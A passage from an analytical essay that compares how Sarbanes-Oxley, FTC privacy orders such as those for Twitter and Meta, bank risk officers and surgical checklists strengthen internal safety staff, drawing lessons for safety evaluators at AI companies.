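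In some of these companies, nobody may have noticed the weakness. In others, an accountant or auditor probably noticed it but was overruled, and the company published an incorrect assessment. The true rate of disclosure may be higher than a third, because the sample leaves out companies that reported a weakness, repaired it and never had to restate.

The shortfall makes official statistics hard to interpret. According to Coates and Srinivasan, outside auditors gave adverse opinions on the controls of 16.9% of companies in 2005 and 2.4% in 2010. Companies may have improved their controls, or they and their auditors may have become less willing to report weak ones.

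### The penalty for honest disclosure

Rice and Weber later studied, with Biyu Wu, what happened to companies that did report their weaknesses. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* describes their study of 659 companies that restated their accounts between late 2004 and 2010. Of these, 134 had reported a material weakness before the restatement. The other 525 had not, although 314 of them admitted one in hindsight.

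The companies that had given a warning generally fared worse. Disclosure raised the likelihood of SEC action by about 6%, and class action lawsuits were 5% to 10% more likely. The companies were also 15% to 26% more likely to replace their top managers and 6% to 9% more likely to change auditor. Rice, Weber and Wu controlled for the size and length of the misstatement and for the stock market's reaction to the restatement. They found much the same pattern in the subset of cases with signs of deliberate misreporting.

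Their explanation is that managers who have disclosed a weakness cannot plausibly claim later that they were unaware of it. An internal auditor's memo also makes it hard for her boss to claim ignorance, so the boss has a reason to discourage her from writing it. Weber said that penalising companies for disclosure was "certainly no way to encourage the candor the law envisions".

The study does not show that disclosing weaknesses is generally a mistake. Rice and Weber had found that companies in poor financial health are more likely to disclose, and statistical controls may not remove all of that difference. The study also covers only companies that later restated their accounts, and a company that discloses a weakness and fixes it may avoid both the restatement and the lawsuits. Punishing managers who knew about a weakness and failed to fix it is reasonable, but it is perverse that managers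 who reported nothing were punished less.

Two years later, Professor Ege, who co-wrote another study of control weaknesses, said its results should give regulators a further incentive to penalise companies that leave weaknesses out of their reports (American Accounting Association, 2017).

Managers have to report a significant deficiency to the outside auditor and the audit committee, but only a material weakness requires them to tell the public that controls are ineffective. An internal auditor's colleagues may therefore accept every fact in her memo and still disagree about whether it describes a significant deficiency or a material weakness. Safety staff face the same kind of dispute when a model is close to a threshold in their company's framework.

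### Costs and results

Complying with section 404 was expensive at first. Coates and Srinivasan cite an estimate of $5.9 million for the average Fortune 1000 company in the first year. Regulators relaxed the auditing standard in 2007, and by 2012 companies worth less than $10 billion paid an average of about $350,000 for the auditor's opinion on their controls. Some small companies appear to have kept their market value below $75 million to stay exempt.

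In a 2013 survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, 80% of the companies that replied thought the auditor's opinion had improved their controls, but only 46% thought it had helped them prevent and detect fraud. A quarter of the companies surveyed replied, and they were judging a process on which they had already spent a lot of money.

There is better evidence that auditors found more fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales calculated that outside auditors' share of detected corporate frauds rose from 6% before the Act to 24% afterwards. But managers also adapted in ways that controls over the accounts could do little about. Cohen, Dey and Lys found that managers manipulated accounting estimates less after 2002, but partly made up for it by changing business decisions, such as how much to produce or spend, to reach profit targets.

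Even licensed outside auditors sometimes let problems pass. Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in 2008, used transactions to look less indebted at the end of each reporting period. A court-appointed examiner found that its auditor, Ernst & Young, had known about the transactions and not questioned them.

Coates and Srinivasan concluded that research could not establish whether the Act's benefits exceeded its costs. The question was still open in June 2025, when Cunningham (2025) told a congressional hearing that companies' controls were now "designed for auditability rather than effectiveness". He argued that restatements remained common and that reporting had not improved in proportion to the effort. Coates and Srinivasan report that restatements fell sharply after an initial rise, but Cunningham may still be right that companies put too much effort into documents that an auditor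 can check.

### What carries over to AI companies

Accountants often disagree, but in the United States they work from a common set of accounting principles. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to register, inspect and discipline audit firms and to set their standards. An internal auditor who thinks the company has recorded revenue too early can cite a rule, and an outside auditor whose licence is at stake can confirm that the rule applies.

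Safety staff can rely less than internal control staff on agreed standards and licensed outside auditors. An evaluator who thinks a model is too deceptive can cite a test, but her colleagues can question whether it measures the right thing and what score would be acceptable. Outside testers can criticise a decision such as the release of Astra, but they have no shared standards to show that it was wrong.

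This limits what an executive could reasonably certify. Few would sign a statement that a model is safe if a mistake could send them to prison, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the statement was false. An executive could certify which tests staff ran, what the results were, and that the published report includes every serious objection. Safety staff could then have the same leverage as an internal auditor who has written a memo, because an executive who had read their objection could not honestly sign a report that left it out.

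An AI company that hid a weakness in its safety controls would be harder to catch than a company that hid one in its financial controls. Rice and Weber could identify hidden weaknesses because companies must correct false accounts, and those corrections show which earlier assurances were wrong. AI companies have no comparable duty to correct a safety finding, so a mistaken finding may be discovered only after an accident, if at all. A law that punished disclosed weaknesses more heavily than hidden ones would therefore do even more damage in AI than in accounting.

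The Act applies to any AI company that lists its shares on an American stock exchange. The company's chief executive and chief financial officer have to certify its accounts, and section 806 protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud against shareholders. That protection might cover an evaluator who reports that the company lied to investors about a model's dangers, but probably not one who reports only that a launch would endanger the public.

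## Privacy and risk officers backed by an outside order

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers every company listed in the United States, whereas the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, writes privacy orders for individual companies that have broken their promises about personal data. Privacy officers at these companies resemble AI safety staff more than accountants do, because they review new products before launch and look for harm that falls mostly on users. A bad launch can therefore hurt many people without doing the company much harm.

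### Why a vague law helped privacy officers

In *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom other professionals had named as leaders in the field, and found that they had considerable influence. The officers credited much of it to FTC enforcement and to state laws that make companies tell people when their data has leaked. They had this influence even though critics in 2011 called American privacy law weak, confusing and incomplete, a description Bamberger and Mulligan largely accepted.

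A breach-notification law works much like section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It lets a company keep poor security but requires it to disclose any breach that results. Before these laws, an executive could hope to keep a leak quiet. Afterwards, a privacy officer could show the executive how a competitor had lost customers and received bad press because of a leak, and warn that the same could happen to their own company. The officer could now get evidence about H, the company's loss from a fault, without waiting for an accident there.

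FTC enforcement helped for a different reason. The agency polices "unfair or deceptive" practices, a standard with no checklist for deciding whether a new feature is acceptable. A company therefore needed someone who could predict what the FTC would object to.

This seems to contradict the social scientist who told Ali and colleagues that unclear law made it hard to argue for any particular step. Enforcement probably explains the difference. The FTC had already brought cases against companies that thought they were complying, while almost nobody was enforcing rules on algorithmic fairness. A vague duty gives staff an argument only if executives believe someone will enforce it.

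Bamberger and Mulligan (2013), in *Privacy in Europe*, extended the work abroad with interviews and questionnaires. Their 2015 book, *Privacy on the Ground*, drew on scores of interviews with privacy officers, engineers, lawyers, advocates and regulators in five countries, according to IAPP's *Bamberger, Mulligan talk 'Privacy on the Ground'*. They found that privacy officers were most influential in the United States and Germany. Officers in France and Spain spent more of their time on registrations and other formalities, and had less influence inside their companies. More detailed rules therefore do not always give staff more power.

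The American officers in the 2011 study were leaders in their profession, and they were describing their own importance. An average privacy officer may have had much less influence. The interviews also do not show how many products changed because an officer objected.

### Privacy work further down the company

In *Designing Without Privacy*, the legal scholar and sociologist Ari Waldman (2017) looked at the people below the chief privacy officer. He accepted that powerful officers were pushing their companies to take privacy seriously, but argued that they could not build it into products alone. Engineers make most of the design decisions, and a policy written at the top may never reach them.

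For his 2021 book, *Industry Unbound*, Waldman conducted 125 interviews over four years and attended product design meetings. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, he found that companies with well-trained, well-meaning privacy staff could still make products that were bad for privacy. The companies limited what these employees could influence and defined their job narrowly as compliance. In the book's introduction, Waldman argued that company routines direct staff towards a version of privacy that suits the business. An employee who spends her week completing templates has little time to ask whether the company should collect the data at all.

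Software vendors can make this easier. For *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman also interviewed vendors' executives and watched product demonstrations. He argued that stronger privacy laws were not producing more privacy partly because companies can buy tools that generate the required documents, which leaves the tools' designers to decide what the law means in practice.

Both accounts can be true of the same company, since a law may raise the status of a department's head while changing little for product reviewers. An AI company's head of safety might truthfully report that she now meets the board every month, even though her evaluators still get one week for their tests. Waldman's interviews, like those of Bamberger and Mulligan, do not measure how often a review changed a launch, and he is a committed critic of the industry. But his research covers engineers as well as privacy specialists,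 so it is better evidence of whether officers' influence reached the product.

### What the FTC required of Twitter

In 2011, after hackers got into Twitter's systems, the FTC ordered the company to run a security programme, undergo outside assessments every two years and be honest about how it protected users' information. While under that order, from about May 2013 to September 2019, Twitter broke its promises about personal data. It took phone numbers and email addresses that people had supplied to secure their accounts and used them to help advertisers target those people. Outside assessors were visiting for most of that period.

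In May 2022 Twitter, since renamed X, agreed to pay $150 million and accept a stricter FTC order lasting 20 years. The company asks the FTC to end the order in X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026), which includes the order's text. The order requires the company to assess the risks before introducing or changing any product that uses personal data. If the company thinks the risks are not material, it must write down why; otherwise, it must conduct a privacy review and produce a written report.

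The report must include 14 elements. The most useful one for staff is probably a list of safeguards that the company considered but did not adopt, with the reason for rejecting each. A reviewer who proposes a safeguard can tell the product manager that, if it is rejected, the reason must go in a document the FTC can demand. The report must also record whether the reviewers approved the product, approved it with conditions or rejected it.

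The review is still an assessment rather than a veto, because the order does not expressly forbid the company to launch a product that the review rejected. Launching after a written rejection would be risky, though, because the FTC can require answers under penalty of perjury within 14 days, and the launch would be an obvious subject for its questions.

The order also makes it harder for the company to rely on its own assurances. An outside, FTC-approved assessor examines the programme every two years and may not base the assessment primarily on what managers say. A senior manager certifies compliance every year, and the company must report within 30 days any leak affecting 250 or more users. AI safety staff could use similar versions of almost all these requirements, although an assessor can check who has access to a database much more easily than whether a model will behave deceptively.

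### The resignations of November 2022

Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022, five months after the order took effect. The company began dismissing about half its employees on 3 November. *Musk's conduct in spotlight of US FTC privacy probe of X* (Swift, 2024) reports that the chief privacy officer, Damien Kieran, told FTC lawyers he lost 15 or 16 people, about half his team, to layoffs and resignations.

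Musk wanted to raise money quickly by selling the blue check mark, which had previously identified verified accounts. Lea Kissner, the chief information security officer, warned him and his lawyer, Alex Spiro, that impostors would buy it. The company launched the service, Twitter Blue, anyway, and people promptly used it to impersonate George W. Bush, LeBron James, and others. Kieran told the FTC that the launch had not gone through the normal privacy and security review, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Almost Violated FTC Privacy Order Before Twitter Staff Stopped Him* (2024).

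Timing weakened the staff's position. The order gave Twitter 180 days, until 22 November, to set up its new privacy and security programme, and the launch came earlier that month. An employee could therefore say that skipping the review was reckless and would soon be illegal, but it was harder to argue that doing so already broke the new rules. New AI laws also leave a gap between when a rule is passed and when it applies, and a company in a hurry can launch during that gap.

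Kissner, Kieran and the chief compliance officer, Marianne Fogarty, resigned on 9 and 10 November. In a resignation email that Swift quotes, Kissner complained of "great personal risk" from the new leadership's decisions. The threat of personal liability gives an officer a reason to refuse, and also to resign if the owner ignores the refusal.

*Senior members of Twitter's privacy, security teams exit* (Ordonez and Wash, 2022) reported that a company lawyer warned in an internal message of legal consequences if Musk did not comply with the FTC's order. Legal Dive quoted a lawyer's message that the legal department would "have to shift the burden to engineers", who would certify their own compliance. The lawyer thought this would expose engineers to great personal and legal risk. Self-certification would also have been hard to reconcile with the order, which makes a senior officer or a team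 of no more than five responsible for decisions about personal data. The message was a prediction made in a chaotic week, so it is weak evidence that engineers later did certify their own work.

Spiro told staff that the order was the company's burden and "the company's liability," according to Fortune (2022). At a late-night meeting on 10 November, Musk told the remaining security staff that he alone was responsible and that he had just had a good call with the FTC. Such assurances may comfort employees, but they also make it easier to overrule an engineer who objects by saying "I could be prosecuted for this."

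The resignations did bring in the FTC, which said publicly the same day that it was watching Twitter with "deep concern". But resigning to raise an alarm has a serious drawback, because the departures left Twitter without a head of privacy, security or compliance just as it was rebuilding its products.

### The employees who did not hand over access

Staff had more success with a different instruction. Musk had invited several outside writers to examine Twitter's internal records for a series of articles known as the Twitter Files. Andrew Sayler, then a director of security engineering, told the FTC that Musk had asked that one of them, the journalist Bari Weiss, get full access to the company's systems. The company created accounts that would have allowed this, but security staff never gave them to her. Instead, employees looked up material for the writers.

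In February 2024 the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, wrote to Republican members of Congress about the episode. According to a Washington Post report in the Sun Journal, she wrote that "staff was right to be concerned" because Musk had directed employees to do things that would have violated the order. The FTC found no evidence of a violation, according to the report, because long-serving security employees had stepped in.

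This is some of the clearest public evidence of employees backed by an outside order changing the outcome of an instruction from a company's leadership. Sayler and Seth Wilson, another security manager, gave matching accounts under oath. Both had left Twitter and criticised its new management, but neither obviously stood to gain from claiming that the company had avoided a violation. The FTC had more to gain from the story, because Republicans were accusing it of harassing Musk and the letter justified its investigation.

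Besides the order, the employees had control of the accounts, so nobody could get in until they acted. OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had no such control over Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India. An AI company could give its safety staff similar leverage by letting them hold the technical permissions for a launch. Anyone who wanted to skip their review would then have to take those permissions away from them.

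Musk also gave up little in the compromise, since the writers still got their material and published their articles. A review of Twitter Blue would have delayed a product he thought the company urgently needed. Under the same owner and in the same month, the order worked when compliance was easy and failed when compliance meant losing time and revenue, as the executive's calculation would predict.

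### What happened to Meta's reviewers

Meta's reviewers had a stronger formal position. The FTC reached a privacy settlement with the company, then called Facebook, in 2012. After the FTC accused it of breaking that settlement, Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion and accept a new order, which took effect in 2020. The order requires a privacy review of every new or modified product before launch, and requires the chief executive to certify compliance every quarter.

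At Meta, this meant that product teams could not release a new feature to billions of users until risk assessors had approved it, according to *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025). Besides privacy, the assessors considered risks such as harm to minors and the spread of false information. A team could launch without their approval only if someone overruled them.

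Internal documents that Allyn and Bond obtained in 2025 showed that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, with a list of requirements. The team then confirms that it has met them. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team generally decides whether to ask for a human review.

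Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. The documents also showed that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for product, told employees the purpose was to simplify decisions and empower product teams.

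A reasonable argument for this is that most changes to an app are minor, and a person who has to approve hundreds of them will stop reading carefully, like Aghion and Tirole's overloaded boss. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told Allyn and Bond that companies will need more AI if they want reviews to be both fast and good, but that people must still check the systems.

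The result depends on how well the questionnaire finds the dangerous projects. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes have a serious fault and people review only 100. Good sorting might send 15 of the faulty changes to a reviewer, while sorting no better than chance would send about two. Product teams fill in the questionnaire, and they want to launch. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

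The FTC's order evidently did not stop Meta from making this change. The wording of Twitter's order, which the FTC modelled on Facebook's, suggests why. It requires the company to conduct an assessment and write a report, but does not require anyone outside the product team to approve the launch. If Meta's order also lacks that requirement, much of the assessors' power came from how Meta had chosen to comply, which Meta could change. A law requiring AI companies to assess their models would leave evaluators in a similar position unless it also specified who does the assessing. Specifying this matters more now that AI models can write a plausible risk assessment in minutes.

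In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reported Protti's explanation that technology could now handle routine work. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* reported more than 100 job cuts and quoted his memo, in which he wrote that "we don't need as many roles". Those affected included managers of product risk programmes, according to GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce*.

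Automation could have given the same reviewers more time for difficult cases, but Meta used at least part of the time saved to reduce staff. The company may have been right that it had too many people doing routine checks. Outsiders cannot tell, because Meta has not published how often human reviewers rejected or changed a product, or how often the automated system does.

European law appears to have protected reviewers better. According to an internal announcement, decisions about products and data in the European Union would stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland. Allyn and Bond linked this to European rules such as the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to police harmful content more strictly.

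### Orders that a regulator can withdraw

A company under an FTC order cannot cancel it but can ask the FTC to do so, as X did in May 2026. X argues in its petition that the people responsible for the old failures have left, that other laws already require most of the same safeguards, and that the order takes engineers away from AI development. It describes what the order now adds as "not protection but paperwork" and says that compliance has cost it nearly $17 million since 2022, or roughly $4 million a year.

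Some of this is persuasive. FTI Consulting, the outside assessor, found no material noncompliance in the two years to May 2025. European law separately requires impact assessments before a company introduces certain services. X also points out that a California appeals court decided that Twitter's privacy policy had disclosed the advertising use, although the state's supreme court is reviewing a narrower question in that case.

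The petition also raises a more general worry that a regulator could use its broad powers under an order to punish a company for its politics. A partner at Ernst & Young, the first assessor, testified that before the work had begun he "felt as if the FTC was trying to influence the outcome". FTC staff also used their powers under the order to ask X which journalists had seen its records, though the agency had a plausible privacy reason to ask, given the instructions Musk had issued. If a regulator did use an order to punish a company, colleagues might see its requests as attacks and safety staff as its allies.

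In a letter published by Senator Markey's office, senators urged the FTC to reject the petition as a "self-serving attempt to evade its legal responsibilities" and stressed that Twitter had violated its first order. X's promise to keep its safeguards anyway gives its staff less leverage than the order does. If the FTC ends the order, a privacy officer who objects to a launch will be able to cite only company policy, which the owner can change at any time, and any foreign or state law that covers the product.

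The FTC (2026) invited public comments on the petition until 2 July and planned to vote after that. Swift (2026) wrote in *X petition could drive changes to 20-year US FTC consent orders* that other large technology companies would probably seek similar relief if X succeeded. The FTC has already set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, on the grounds that the order burdened innovation (Hogan Lovells, *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*).

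Meta is contesting who controls its order. Its lawyer told a federal judge in Washington that the court, not the FTC, had exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. The dispute matters to a privacy reviewer because it could affect whether a change of government can remove her backing. A court is slower to change its position than an agency whose leaders the president appoints, so she might be safer if Meta won.

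### Stronger risk officers at banks

Researchers have rarely been able to measure whether powerful privacy officers prevent harm. The data on banks are better, because banks' losses show up in their accounts and share prices. A bank chief risk officer's job is also much like a head of safety's, since she may have to tell traders and lenders to give up profitable business to avoid a loss that might never happen.

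Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how strong and independent this function was at large American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. Part of the index measures whether the bank has a chief risk officer, whether she is an executive officer, whether she is among the bank's five highest-paid executives, and how her pay compares with the chief executive's. The rest covers the board's risk committee, including whether it has an independent director with financial experience and how often it meets. They combined these measures using a statistical method that gives more weight to those that tend to rise and fall together.

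A risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's is used as a measure of independence, on the idea that it reflects how much she matters to the bank. If the chief executive earns $10 million, a risk officer on $4 million is probably harder to ignore than one on $400,000.

Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis performed better and had fewer bad loans during it. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured by how far a bank's shares fell on its worst trading days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

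A cautious bank may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans, so the officer could be a sign of caution rather than its cause. The bias can also run the other way if banks in risky businesses hire stronger risk officers because they need them. Ellul and Yerramilli reduced these problems by using the previous year's score and by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes constant differences between banks. This comparison does not remove the effect of a new chief executive who adopts a more careful strategy and promotes the risk officer in the same year.

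In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did better in the crisis than those whose officer reported to the chief executive. This suggests that an AI company's head of safety would benefit from reporting directly to the board, though cautious banks may also be more likely to choose this arrangement.

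In both studies, banks had mostly chosen how much power to give their risk officers. American law began requiring large banks to have a risk committee only after the crisis, and the Federal Reserve then required the largest to have a chief risk officer who reported to both that committee and the chief executive. The studies therefore support giving risk officers power, but they do not show that a bank forced to appoint one would give that officer as much power as a bank that wanted one.

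Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) gave a reason to doubt it. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, they found that large American banks used more new and risky derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets or events) after appointing a chief risk officer. They suggested that the new officers cared about maximising returns for a given level of risk, and that other managers policed themselves less once risk had become somebody else's job. Smith and colleagues' product manager made the same assumption when trusting that others had already approved a product.

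These findings can be reconciled, because a bank can appoint a risk officer without giving her rank, pay or access to the board. A bank that does this may make its other managers less cautious without gaining much from the officer. An AI company could make the same mistake if it created a senior safety post to satisfy a regulator but gave it no control over launches.

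## Surgical checklists and the power to speak up

Surgical checklists set aside a moment in each operation when the nurse has to say something, whatever her rank. This is useful because a bank can raise its risk officer's rank and pay, but a hospital cannot make every nurse senior to the surgeon she works with. Researchers have been able to test whether checklists reduce deaths and complications, because hospitals perform many operations and quickly learn whether patients survive. Some health authorities also made checklists compulsory, so researchers can roughly compare hospitals that adopted them willingly with hospitals that had little choice.

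### Three pauses in an operation

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. It has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud at three points in the operation (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009, *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*).

The first pause, the "sign in", comes before the anaesthetic. At least a nurse and an anaesthesia professional confirm that the patient has verified her identity, the operation and its site, and that she has consented. They also check for allergies, breathing problems and the risk of heavy bleeding.

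Just before the first cut, everyone stops for the "time out". They confirm they have introduced themselves by name and role. The surgeon describes the critical steps, how long the operation should take and how much blood the patient may lose. The anaesthesia staff raise any concerns about this patient, and the nurses report on sterility, equipment and anything else that worries them. The team also confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour.

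At the "sign out", before the patient leaves the room, a nurse reads out the remaining items, checking that every needle, sponge and instrument is accounted for and that any tissue sample has the right label. The nurse, surgeon and anaesthesia professional then discuss what the patient will need during recovery.

A surgeon who has forgotten the antibiotics will usually be glad of a reminder, but a nurse will find it much harder to speak up if she thinks the surgeon is about to make a bad decision. *Reframing workplace safety, wellbeing, and performance among operating room nurses*, a research review, notes that nurses may fear colleagues will dismiss a concern or treat it as a challenge to authority.

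The time out lets the nurse speak without interrupting anyone. When her turn comes, she must either raise her concern or let the whole room believe she has none. The introductions are also meant to help, on the theory that people who have spoken once find it easier to speak again. But the nurse has no veto, and the surgeon can listen to her and still carry on as planned.

### The eight pilot hospitals

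Between October 2007 and September 2008, Haynes and colleagues studied eight hospitals in places as different as Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. They collected data on 3,733 patients before introducing the checklist and 3,955 patients afterward. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

These hospitals had a lot of help. Their managers had to support the project, a local investigator led it, and a data collector worked on it full time. The researchers told each hospital where its care had fallen short and visited every site. They also studied only one to four operating rooms at each hospital, so local leaders could concentrate on a few teams.

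The study had no control group, so it cannot rule out that care would have improved anyway. Haynes and colleagues thought this unlikely because the study took less than a year. They took more seriously the possibility that staff did better because they knew someone was studying them (the Hawthorne effect). Results were similar whether or not a data collector was in the room, but staff knew about the study either way.

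The checklist may have worked in more than one way. At one hospital, the complication rate fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, mostly because far fewer surgical wounds became infected. The share of patients there who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%. Better-timed antibiotics could explain much of the drop in complications even if no nurse ever challenged a surgeon.

Another hospital was already taking all six measured precautions for 94% of its patients, and that share did not change. Its complication rate still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better communication could explain this, but so could the Hawthorne effect. Haynes and colleagues could not measure how often teams introduced themselves or held the briefings, so their data don't show whether nurses spoke up more.

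### A randomised trial in Norway

Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, used a stronger design called a stepped-wedge trial. They introduced a Norwegian version of the checklist in five surgical specialties at two hospitals, one specialty at a time and in random order. The staggered starts make it easier to separate the effect of the checklist from a general improvement at the hospitals.

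Complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 11.5%, and patients went home almost a day earlier on average. Operations took no longer than before, so the pauses put little burden on the hospitals. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The 11.5% covers only the 2,263 operations in which teams used all three parts of the checklist. Across all 3,083 operations after its introduction, the rate was 12.4%. The second figure is fairer because teams may be more likely to skip a checklist in an emergency, when the patient is already in danger.

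Together the two figures imply that about 15% of operations had complications when the team used only part of the checklist or none, still well below 19.9%. Something besides the checklist may therefore have helped. For example, orthopaedic surgery, which had far fewer complications than heart and chest surgery, made up 33% of the operations before the change and 55% afterwards. But after Haugen and colleagues adjusted for specialty and for how ill the patients were, the odds of a complication were still nearly twice as high without the checklist.

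### Ontario makes hospitals report

Governments adopted the surgical checklist without waiting for a randomised trial. When the pilot results appeared in January 2009, Britain, Ireland, Jordan and the Philippines already had nationwide programmes, according to Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009). *WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery* reports that a British safety agency told all hospitals in England and Wales to introduce the checklist by February 2010.

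From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. More than a third of the 101 hospitals in a later study started using one in April 2010. That study, *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014), compared more than 200,000 operations before and after each hospital adopted its checklist.

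The risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that was not statistically significant, and the complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%. No single hospital had a significant change in deaths. Six had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more, but with 101 hospitals, chance alone would produce about five such results.

The Ontario figures are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so they do not show that the checklist was useless. A 20% fall would save many lives across a province. But it is very unlikely that deaths fell nearly as much in Ontario as in the pilot hospitals, where they almost halved. Ontario may also have had less room to improve, because about 60% of its patients went home the same day and few of them would have died with or without the checklist.

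Urbach and colleagues may have measured the results too early. They looked at the fourth to sixth months after each hospital introduced its checklist, and a team may need longer than that to change how its members talk to each other. Urbach and colleagues got similar results with longer and shorter periods, but a before-and-after comparison over months could still miss a change that took years.

### What a record of 98% can hide

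Another reply is that many Ontario teams did not really use the checklist, although hospitals reported using it in 92% of operations in the spring of 2010 and in at least 98% after that. Dr Leape, a Harvard safety expert, responded in an editorial published alongside the Ontario study. The Hospitalist summarised the editorial under the headline *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

Figures from elsewhere support him. In the Norwegian trial, teams used the whole checklist in 73% of operations. After one Dutch hospital made the checklist mandatory, its teams fully completed it in only 39% of operations, according to a study that Urbach and colleagues cite. *Attitudes and compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist* reports overall compliance of 79.8% in 860 operations that trained observers watched at five Chinese hospitals. These hospitals may differ from Ontario's, and the studies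 counted compliance in different ways. A direct test would compare an observer's notes from the operating room with the hospital's own record.

Each Ontario hospital reported checklist completion as a single percentage, counted by its own staff. Often an operating-room nurse decided whether a team had completed the checklist. She might have to record that a surgeon had ignored the time out, then work with him again the next morning. The rule made her position more awkward without giving her any more power over the surgeon.

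In the Dutch results, the odds of death fell by 77% for patients whose teams completed the whole checklist, but did not fall for patients whose teams completed only part of it. Urbach and colleagues warned that selection probably explains much of this difference, because a team rushing to save a dying patient has less time for a checklist. The results therefore don't show that completing the last few items saves most of the lives.

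A regulator can improve compliance by sending inspectors. One of the five Chinese hospitals had a team that inspected the operating rooms and could impose sanctions, and compliance there was close to 100%. This fits the executive's calculation, since inspectors raise the chance of detection. But an inspector can tell whether a nurse reads out an item far more easily than whether the nurse is keeping a doubt to herself.

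### Hospitals that chose to take part

Harvard Gazette's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post surgical deaths* describes a voluntary twelve-step programme open to every hospital in South Carolina. Participating hospitals adapted the checklist to their needs, tested it on a small scale, and then observed and coached teams as they used it. Fourteen hospitals, which handled nearly 40% of the state's inpatient surgery, finished the programme.

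*Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017), a later study led by Haynes, compared these hospitals with 44 others. Between 2010 and 2013, the share of patients who died within 30 days of inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% at the hospitals that finished the programme. At the others it rose from 3.50% to 3.71%, though that increase could be due to chance. The two groups had followed similar trends before the programme began.

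That comparison is better than a simple before-and-after study, but the hospitals had sorted themselves into the two groups. Those that completed twelve steps probably had managers who cared about safety and staff who cooperated, and they may also have been making other improvements. The surgeon Atul Gawande, senior author of the pilot study, told Medical Xpress (2017) that checklists would not reduce deaths if teams treated them "as just ticking a box".

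Deaths can fall without hospitals sorting themselves in this way, as they did in Scotland, where the national patient safety programme introduced checklists in all acute surgical hospitals. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* summarises a study of admissions from 2000 to 2014, which found that the checklist was associated with a 36.6% relative reduction in deaths after surgery. Patients who did not have surgery saw no similar improvement, so it is less likely that Scottish hospitals were simply getting better overall. However, the checklist was only one part of the programme, and other parts may also have helped surgical patients.

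### Why the mandate did less

The results from Ontario and South Carolina do not establish that making a checklist mandatory ruins it. Nobody randomly assigned hospitals to a mandate or a voluntary programme, and the two places also had different patients, baseline death rates and amounts of support.

Training probably accounts for part of the gap. Urbach and colleagues pointed out that, apart from the original pilot, the studies with large effects had either trained whole teams or used a much longer checklist that covered a patient's entire stay. Ontario did not require formal team training before hospitals began reporting, although 97 of its 101 hospitals said they had used some educational programme or special intervention.

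Willingness to use the checklist may matter less than it seems. Urbach and colleagues reasoned that hospitals that adopted it early were probably keener on it, but these hospitals did no better than the late adopters. The adoption date is a crude measure of enthusiasm, though, since an eager manager may have had reluctant surgeons.

The early studies probably also exaggerated what a checklist can do, because hospitals with good results are more likely to publish them. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes several with little or no effect. At a British orthopaedic unit, complications fell from 8.5% to 7.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. In an American study, infections after bowel surgery fell by half, but deaths and most other infections did not change significantly, even though the teams had received training and coaching.

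The most likely explanation is that both the checklist and the way hospitals introduce it matter. The Norwegian trial is strong evidence that checklists have some effect, and the Ontario study is strong evidence that a reporting rule alone doesn't produce most of the benefit. Safety staff at an AI company should therefore be careful about citing the pilot hospitals in support of a mandatory launch checklist, because those hospitals also had local leaders, supportive managers and feedback on their own failures, which a law requiring only the checklist would not provide.

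### Do people find it easier to speak?

Death and complication rates are only indirect evidence about speaking up, since a checklist can reduce both by reminding people about antibiotics. Some researchers have instead asked staff about speaking up.

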